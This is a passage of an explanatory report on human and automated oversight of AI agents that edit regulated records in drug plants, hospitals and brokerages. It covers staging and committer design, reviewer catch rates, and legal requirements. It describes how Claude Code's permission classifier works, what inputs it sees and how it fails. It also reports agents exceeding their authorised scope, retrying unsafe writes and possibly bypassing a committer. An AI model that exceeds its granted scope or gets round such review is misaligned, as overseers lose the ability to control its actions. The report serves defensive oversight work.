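Suppose analysts had already corrected the unit in seven of the 12 results whose proposals were rejected, entered a repeat test in three and only added a comment to two. The seven need nothing more. For the three with repeat tests, an analyst should decide which result stands. For the two with comments, the agent can propose the same correction again, based on the new version.

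Whether an agent retries after a rejection depends partly on the information in the rejection message. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,839 rejections after which no retry was safe. Agents tried again in 48.2 percent of cases when the message included only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6 percent when the message included the record's current state, and to 1.6 percent when it also included the failed condition and its current value. These were small models, and larger ones might retry less often. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for shared code that gives a rejected agent the current file and a list of changes since the agent last read it. The system then briefly reserves the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

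A version check on the laboratory results would have missed the three released batches, because the plant records a release in its batch table and the result itself stays at version 1. The committer therefore has to check both tables. Even then, someone could release a batch just after the committer checks it.

Zheng and colleagues tested a similar problem, in which one program deletes a file record while another adds a reference to it. A check on the file record alone allowed the unsafe deletion in all 100 trials. Adding a lookup in the reference table caught references the other program had already saved, but missed all those it was still saving when the deletion began. The deletion was safe in every trial only when both programs had to lock the file record first. In the plant, the committer and the release program would both have to lock the batch in the same way.

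Suppose the three released batches have stored results of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.30. The true figures are 0.36, 0.44 and 0.60, so the third batch is over the limit and may already be in pharmacies. Its record still needs a correcting entry, but the plant should link that entry to the investigation. Otherwise, a later reader might think the plant knowingly released a batch with a result of 0.60.

### Correcting entries and rollback

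Rolling back a table after a commit removes later entries, just as restoring a backup does. Tagliabue and Greco say people can always return a table to an earlier state, and count this as a safety feature, which is sensible for a table that software can rebuild from its sources. If the plant rolled back its laboratory results on Wednesday, it would lose Monday's corrections, even though someone may have rejected a batch on Tuesday because of one of them.

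Suppose the plant learns on Wednesday that its product list gave the wrong tablet weight for one product. Ten of the 225 corrected results came from that product, whose tablets weigh 0.4 grams. One of the ten, R-1187, was 0.20 milligrams per tablet, which is 0.50 milligrams per gram. The plant adds a second correcting entry for it, and the record now shows 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, with a reason for each change. The committer can add all ten entries in a single run. This can be as easy for the user as pressing an undo button, but the earlier entries stay readable, as record law generally requires.

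FHIR works similarly on servers that keep old versions of a record, because HL7 provides no way to edit them. Deleting a record adds an entry marked as deleted and leaves the earlier versions in place. But a server may erase a record and its entire history if its owner's policy calls for that, so a hospital has to check what its own server does.

Database branching doesn't provide this history automatically. Git4Data keeps unnamed past versions only for a short period, such as 24 hours, and keeps older ones only if someone has named a snapshot. Its merge also has no built-in field for the reason behind each change. An agent working on a branch of regulated data should therefore add correcting entries instead of overwriting values and relying on the database to keep the old ones.

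### Effects that no entry can reverse

A correcting entry changes what the record shows but cannot recall tablets from a pharmacy. *Atomix* (2026) sorts effects by how far they can be undone. In its travel booking example, the traveller can get a refund on a flight hold and cancel a hotel room for a fee, but nobody can take back a confirmation email.

The same differences appear at a brokerage. If an agent's order to buy 1,000 shares is waiting, the broker can usually cancel it. Once the trade has executed at $50.00, the broker generally has to sell the shares. If the price has fallen to $49.40, the sale loses $600 before fees, and both trades stay in the books. A released batch of tablets is even harder to reverse, because the plant can recall unsold tablets but not those that patients have taken.

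Such follow-up actions can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats an action that compensates for an earlier one as a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. For example, an agent that was allowed to buy the shares may not be allowed to sell them.

It is therefore safer to hold back outside effects until the checks have finished. *Cordon* (2026), by Chen, Dong and colleagues, describes a system that does this. Edits to local files go to a temporary copy, while messages and requests to other services wait in an outbox. The system examines the whole task before it saves the edits and sends the messages and requests. In a hospital, this could stop an alert about a proposed potassium result from reaching a doctor before anyone had accepted the result.

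Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks that each led to a policy violation. Without it, all 45 violations took effect. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks came from areas such as coding and office work, not regulated records. Once Cordon has released a message, it can record what happened and support a follow-up, but it can't roll the message back.

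If a bad record has already caused outside effects, the organisation first has to find those effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, recommends that each outside effect be linked to the records that justified it. The plant could then list every batch it had released because of the 240 results. Few systems offer much help with this, as only 27 of the 435 works in the survey described any rollback mechanism.

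### Does staging only move the risk to the committer?

The committer holds the write permission that the agent no longer has, so a fault in it could damage many records. In an undated bug report on GitHub, a developer describes a FHIR service that appeared to ignore If-Match conditions when several updates arrived as one transaction. It saved the updates regardless of the records' current versions and returned no error. A plant can test for this fault by deliberately submitting a stale proposal and checking that the committer rejects it.

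The committer may also lose its connection just after saving a correction and receive an error. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes, an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the committer tried again, it could add the same correction twice, but a version check would block the second attempt because the result would already be at version 2. The committer could then search the record for the proposal's number to find out whether the first attempt had worked.

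Even so, the committer is much easier to control than the agent. It is a short, fixed program with no language model, so instructions hidden in a laboratory note cannot change what it does. The plant can validate it like any other software. Its credential can also be very narrow, such as permission to add correcting entries to impurity results but not to change or delete existing ones. GitHub's design can also limit how many times each operation runs. The committer writes only what someone has accepted, whereas an agent with the same credential could write any value.

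Staging offers much less protection against a proposal that is plausible but wrong. If the wrong tablet weight gets past the rule checks and the reviewer, the committer will save the wrong values. Zheng and colleagues left five hazards out of their predicate check, and all five got through it, including an expired approval. Catching these errors depends on the people who write the rules and review the proposals. The plant can limit the damage by committing ten corrections first and having an analyst compare them with the instrument files before committing the other 230.

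The separation also depends on the agent being unable to read the committer's credential, edit the committer's code or mark its own proposals as accepted. With any of these abilities, it could change records on its own authority. Workflow settings can also bypass human approval. GitHub, for example, lets customers set up workflows that merge an agent's pull requests automatically, with or without a person reviewing them first. If a plant used such a setup without review for its laboratory results, changes would still go through the rule and version checks, but no person would have accepted them.

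## How often do people catch a bad change when asked to approve it?

A staged change can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, and then only the reviewer can keep it out of the official record. The largest study of how often people stop a bad action, published by Anthropic in August 2026, comes from programming. People blocked about one dangerous command in seven.

### The 1,053-tester study

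Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Because only the text changed, approving the command did no damage.

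The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The researchers also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a language model called a classifier decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
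| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That was 76 percentage points more than the testers blocked alone, but only 0.6 points more than the classifier blocked alone.

The testers added even less protection than their own catch rate would suggest. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to spot too. An organisation that puts a tired reviewer behind a classifier should expect little extra protection. A reviewer who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but Anthropic did not test this.

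Approval fatigue is the loss of attention people experience as they answer many prompts. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

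### How the classifier decides

Many of Claude Code's actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic explained in its earlier post on auto mode, tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because programmers can review them through version control. If a drug plant kept its master production records as files in that folder, an agent could rewrite them without the classifier checking the changes. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them.

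The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent.

Both stages compare the action with more than twenty block rules, such as those against irreversible deletion and switching off logs. They then check a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

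The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because they may contain malicious instructions.

The classifier is poorly suited to checking the content of records because it doesn't receive tool results. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to enter the latest potassium result, and the agent submits 6.1 when the laboratory reported 4.1. The classifier receives her request and the 6.1, but not the laboratory's figure, so it can't detect the error. It might still stop the agent from deleting the chart. The 89 percent catch rate in Anthropic's study applies to dangerous commands, not false entries.

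The classifier also does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, the classifier missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher miss rate in an independent test. The test used 128 software operations tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as one to delete old files without saying whose. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 within it. The checkers in two rival products approved 93 percent (Codex) and 80 percent (Qwen Code) of the out-of-scope actions.

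Much of this was hardly the checkers' fault, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request and submitted the same actions again, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67 to 8 percent, and its rate of wrongly blocked actions fell from 42 to 2 percent. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the rules stated. But the added rules were complete and correct, and real instructions often aren't.

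A plant can apply this with little effort by telling an agent that it may correct the new instrument's impurity results only for half-gram tablets in unreleased batches, instead of just telling it to fix the results.

### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts.

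Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They clearly pay more attention to plans. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 percent does not show how many dangerous plans they catch.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

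Working on dangerous systems does not seem to make developers more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Of those surveyed, these 65 are the most similar to developers who maintain record software for a plant or hospital, though the survey relies on self-reports.

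Anthropic's last comparison measured actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

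These figures are hard to interpret because they cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would be flagged and contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic does not report how often the systems flagged each kind of session, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall rates.

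Users also choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. Serious harm is more likely in such sessions, even if he checks carefully. The tester study avoids this problem because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

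According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so organisations that rely on a person to approve each command need to check their settings. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

### Does the 13.6 percent apply to record review?

Anthropic's testers differed from a plant's reviewers in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. They were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have hurt them, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also judged commands, whereas a record reviewer checks whether a value matches its source. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. The company still recommends that people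 review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Two smaller experiments, neither run by a company selling the product, found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action, such as reading recent bank transactions, in plain language. People who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of those that went beyond the task. However, such actions made up more than a third of the prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw only one bad action in a whole session.

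In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an agent that sometimes contained a silent defect, an error that the available tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. They could see the requirements and the code and run their own tests, so their task resembles record review more closely than a permission prompt does.

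The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A plant might therefore learn more from timing each review than from asking reviewers how sure they are, although a slow reviewer isn't necessarily careful.

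### Doctors and radiologists

The closest evidence on professionals who approve drafts is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, 20 primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit each draft before sending it. On average, they missed two-thirds of the drafts with errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

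The study was small, and doctors may treat drafts differently in daily work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. Fewer bad drafts may therefore reach patients than the simulation suggests, but a doctor can edit a draft and still miss an error, such as a wrong dose.

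One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Lack of skill can't explain these drops, because the same radiologists rated most mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right.

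AI training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received the advice unaltered. After statistical adjustment, the group given the errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

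In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a study of Chinese hospitals, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 300 finished reports that contained known errors, such as "left" for "right" or 5 centimetres for 5 millimetres. The radiologists found and correctly classified 45 to 67 percent of the errors, compared with 96 percent for the language model Qwen3. They probably noticed more than this, because misclassified errors counted as misses.

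Everyone in the comparison, including Qwen3, had only the text of the reports. Qwen3 could therefore detect that a report described a fracture and then concluded there was none, but not that the radiologist had missed a fracture in the image. Similarly, a model that reads only a batch record could detect a weight that differs between two pages, but not the same wrong weight entered on both.

Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The high starting rate may have helped, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes have reason to keep looking. If so, more accurate agents could make reviewers worse at catching errors, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct proposals in a row expects the next one to be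 correct.

Omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. An agent that leaves a failed test out of a batch record summary could therefore be more dangerous than one that copies a number wrongly.

Automation bias also does not appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations in which doctors wrote much the same notes whether or not they had received the chatbot's assessment. This suggests the doctors did not simply copy the assessment, but the researchers did not plant errors to test whether they would catch them.

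### Fewer and larger decisions

The fall from 17 to 5 percent over a session suggests that an organisation should ask its reviewers fewer questions. Each question should probably also cover more, since reviewers rejected 39 percent of plans.

In Yan's experiment, asking people to review fewer actions did not help them block more of the unrequested ones. In one group, a model handled the eight actions it judged safe and passed the other ten to a person, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked about 54 percent of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the 60 percent blocked by people who decided on all 18. The reason may be that 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

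A third group set standing rules in advance, such as never letting the agent spend money. This group blocked only 40 percent, mainly because people chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so the comparison is less reliable than it would be in a fully randomized experiment.

Errors are also easier to miss in a large decision. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large changes or changes to several files difficult to review. For the 240 impurity corrections, the plant could ask its reviewer to approve the rule (double each reading because the tablets weigh half a gram) and then look individually at any result that does not fit. The reviewer would probably give the rule more thought than the 180th correction. But if the tablet weight is wrong, that one approval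 could put many wrong values into the record.

### Displayed differences and sources

A reviewer can judge an edit more easily from the old and new values than from the command that makes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products show differences for file edits, but that most prompts in real use contain only a single-line command.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who inspect code diffs were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including access to regulated data and changes to database settings. The survey can't show that seeing diffs made them careful, because careful developers may be more likely to inspect diffs.

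A display of differences shows what will change but not whether the change is right. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could read all the code and still missed most of the silent defects. For a record, the display should therefore include the source, so that the reviewer sees the agent's 6.1 next to the laboratory's 4.1. Given the mammography results, it may be safer still for the reviewer to read the source and enter the value before seeing the agent's figure. This would take longer, so a plant might reserve it for values that decide whether a batch passes.

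*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. This would help a reviewer see that a correction to an unreleased batch is less risky than one that triggers a message to a doctor.

The agent's explanation could help or mislead a reviewer. In an experiment with 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice, according to the trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its classifier performed worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. Reviewers should probably see the steps they can check against a source, such as "0.20 divided by 0.5 is 0.40", but not the agent's assurance that the change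 is safe.

### Planted test errors

An organisation can slip known errors into the review queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. Warning people that an AI system makes mistakes also has some effect by itself. In the experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of those warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 percent of the others.

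Direct experience of an error may have a stronger effect, but the effect seems to fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers sometimes received code that visibly failed its tests. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and programmers who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not.

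The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second half, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could also explain the improvement. If planted errors work, a facility would probably have to use them often and promptly tell reviewers which ones they had missed.

Staging lets an organisation plant errors without putting false data in the official record. The organisation can attach a test marker, hidden from the reviewer, to a proposal, and the committer can refuse to save that proposal whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic used a similar safeguard in its study, changing the text of a prompt but not the command behind it.

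Planted errors would also give the plant a catch rate for its own reviewers and records, which no published study can supply. A precise estimate would require a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss two-thirds of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, about 44 percent of errors will get past both. That would be a large improvement over one reviewer, but reviewers tend to miss the same errors. An error that looks plausible to one tired analyst will often look plausible to the next, just as most of the commands that got past Anthropic's classifier also got past the testers.

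Junior radiologists at one hospital drafted reports, and senior radiologists checked them. When Wang and colleagues had two experts read all 95,582 reports from that hospital, 4.6 percent still contained an error. We can't tell what share of the original errors the senior radiologists caught without knowing how many the junior radiologists made.

A second reviewer that works differently from the first may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light based on how three other models rated its advice on that case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval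 1.4 to 13.9). They received both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

A plant could use the same idea to direct its reviewers' limited attention. A second model with access to the instrument files could mark the proposals it disagrees with, and a person could open the source for each of those. Reviewers should also check the sources for some unmarked proposals, or they may come to treat unmarked proposals as already approved.

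## Whose approval counts, and which changes need it?

Reviewers miss many errors, but a US drug plant must still have a person review what its AI agents produce. FDA took this position in a letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab on 2 April 2026, after inspecting the firm's Michigan plant in October 2025.

Purolea's AI agents wrote specifications, procedures and master production or control records, and nobody at the firm reviewed them. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) cites 21 CFR 211.22(c) for this lack of review. That rule makes a plant's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures that affect a drug's quality. The letter also cites 211.100 for the firm's lack of process validation.

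If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Approval by the programmer who set up the agent or by another agent would not count. Read literally, the requirement would cover all 240 impurity corrections in the earlier example. But a warning letter addresses one firm's violations and is not a regulation. FDA does not explain how thorough the review must be, or whether one decision can cover many similar outputs.

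AI was a small part of the case. The inspector found insects, filth and leaves in the building. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes, had not adequately tested its ingredients, and had not reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classed two of its products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how FDA would treat a well-run plant whose reviewer missed one bad edit.

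Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thinks FDA objects to the lack of review of documents drafted with AI, not to the drafting itself. She adds that nobody at the firm knew enough to recognise bad advice. If she is right, signatures from the same staff would have achieved little, because they could have read every page the agent wrote without noticing that process validation was missing.

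### Why an agent cannot sign

Under Part 11, an electronic signature is as legally binding as a handwritten one. Each signature must belong to one person, whose identity the firm has verified, and nobody else may reuse it. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. For the impurity corrections, "D. Okafor, Monday, 14:00, approved" would include all three.

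A plant can make a good audit trail entry by giving an agent a unique identifier and recording the time of everything it does, but the agent is not an individual whom a signature can bind. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that a person can share the work with a model but cannot share the signature with it.

An agent must not use another person's signature either. Under Part 11, a signature that does not use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password, and only its owner may use it. The firm must also set up its system so that nobody can misuse a signature without another person's help. An agent with Okafor's ID and password could sign for her without anyone's help. During one continuous session, the first signing requires both components but each later signing requires only one, so an agent working in her open session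 might need only a saved password.

Part 11 governs how electronic signatures work, while the predicate rules determine which records need them. For example, Part 211 requires one person to sign a master production record and a second person to independently check and sign it. Part 11 has no general requirement for an authorised electronic signature when agents finalise changes to validated systems, although Acharya claims it does in *Autonomy Without Architecture*, a post on ISPE's blog. Requiring one is still a sensible policy for a plant to adopt.

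### What FINRA expects of brokers

Brokers have more freedom to decide where a person must approve an agent's work. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and suited to its business. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, confirms that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can easily trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to monitor an agent's access to systems, and how to track and restrict its actions. Ruppert says in a disclaimer that his post on agents creates no new legal requirements.

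A broker therefore does not break a FINRA rule merely by letting an agent reconcile accounts without approval for each edit. If the agent caused losses, FINRA could still ask whether the firm's supervision had been reasonable. A firm that had ignored the published list of risks would have trouble defending itself.

Some older rules require a person's approval for particular changes. Under FINRA Rule 4515, a broker cannot change the account named on an order unless a registered principal (a supervisor with a specific licence) approves the change in writing. The principal must first be personally informed of the essential facts. If an agent proposes moving a trade from account A to account B, a registered principal therefore has to approve it.

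### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

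A supervisor who can watch an agent, reject its output and shut it down might satisfy Article 14 without approving any individual entries. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For records, the power to refuse an edit is more useful than the power to stop an agent, because a doctor may act on a false potassium result before anyone stops the agent that entered it.

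Many record-editing agents may fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* describes draft guidelines on that category, which the European Commission put out for consultation until 23 July 2026. AI used as a safety component of a medical device can be high-risk, as can systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. An agent that compares batch weights with balance printouts does not obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk categories. The EU's drug manufacturing rules are therefore likely to matter more for such an agent than Article 14.

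### A qualified person for every change

Because the law leaves so much open, organisations have to choose a policy. The most cautious is to have a qualified person approve every change to a regulated record. Its supporters can point out that even a low error rate does serious harm when an agent makes many changes. If an agent gets one patient history in a thousand wrong, a hospital that adds 10,000 histories to its charts will have about ten false ones, and later doctors will rely on them.

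*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar argument from interviews with 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025. The head of a health AI company warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would eventually cause "terrible mistakes". Nearly all participants said that clinical AI systems still needed ongoing human oversight, and one described the systems as "0% autonomous".

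A professor of biomedical engineering pointed out that liability for the outcome is one reason a surgeon may distrust an AI tool. Requiring the surgeon's approval at least gives them a chance to refuse, and it need not cancel the time the tool saves. The same professor described an assistant for programming brain implants that cut the clinician's work from fifteen minutes per patient to five, including time to review the settings.

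The interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of what works. The sample was small, the researchers found some participants through referrals, and many participants develop or study AI rather than treat patients. The interviews also took place before the 2026 hospital agents described earlier were in use.

Drapeau would make approval more demanding by qualifying each reviewer for a particular system, version and task. He compares this to how drug plants test sterile production. Operators run the whole process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and any microbial growth shows that the people and the process together failed to keep it sterile. A plant could similarly test whether a reviewer working under time pressure can spot an invented reference or an altered fact. The plant would have to reassess the reviewer when the vendor updated the model.

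Even a well-qualified reviewer can miss an error that shows up only across many records. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from a plant's procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the client compared several months of ratings, it found that one site's deviations were always rated low or medium, though some should have been rated high. The model was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The model gave lower ratings to reports that lacked words such as "sterile".

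The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This requirement probably protects the records better than another approval of each rating would have.

### Approval according to risk

Acharya argues that requiring approval for every action would remove the reason for using an agent, while a single approval at the end would miss errors that build up along the way. He proposes three tiers in a post on ISPE's blog. ISPE does not endorse the posts on its blog, so the tiers are not an ISPE standard.

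| Risk | Examples | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Formatting documents, sorting metadata | Checks a random sample each week |
| Medium | Reconciling data between departments, screening promotional material | Reviews an item if the system's confidence is below 95 percent or the item breaks a rule |
| High | Submissions to regulators, patient safety data, changes to regulated systems | Reviews and signs every item before it takes effect |

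This approach saves reviewers' limited attention for the changes that can do the most harm. Acharya reports that organisations with structured review redirect 40 to 55 percent of their manual review time to analysis and decisions, but he does not name the organisations or explain how they measured this.

The medium tier depends on a confidence score that may be a poor guide to accuracy. Drapeau points out that the probability a language model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true. An agent can assign high confidence to a potassium result of 6.1 when the laboratory reported 4.1. Comparing the entry with its source would be a much better way to decide whether a person needs to see it.

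Sorting changes into tiers by the type of work can also go wrong. Acharya puts metadata sorting in the low tier, but the category of an archived batch record may determine when the plant deletes it. If an agent chooses the wrong category and a clean-up program runs that night, the weekly sample comes too late to save the record. The plant should therefore base the tier on the harm a wrong edit could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

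### Generative models kept out of critical uses

Draft Annex 22, the proposed EU guidance on AI in drug manufacturing, is stricter. It would allow AI in critical uses only if the model stays fixed during use and always gives the same output for the same input. Critical uses are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Generative AI and large language models should not be used for these, but they could still do non-critical work, with qualified people having the final say on their output, as Calcott (2025) explains in *EMA Issues Revised Annex 11, New Annex 22, And Associated Documents*.

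The draft does not mention agents. Drapeau reasons that an agent built on a language model counts as generative, so the exclusion would cover it.

The case for excluding these models rests on how hard they are to test. Drapeau, who is not defending the exclusion, identifies four of the draft's controls that they may be unable to meet:

- The plant must test the model on data it has never seen, but a plant that buys a language model usually cannot find out what was in its training data.
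- The system should show which features led to a result. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.
- The model should mark a case as undecided when its confidence is low, but a language model can be confidently wrong.
- The plant must control changes to the model, but a vendor may update a hosted model without the plant noticing.

Human review could in principle make up for weak testing. Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft, a plant that tests a model less must monitor the operator's training and performance, keep records of the reviews and perhaps check every output. But if a plant can learn little about a language model by testing it, nearly all the protection depends on the reviewer. Reviewers often miss errors, so keeping the model out of critical work is a reasonable precaution.

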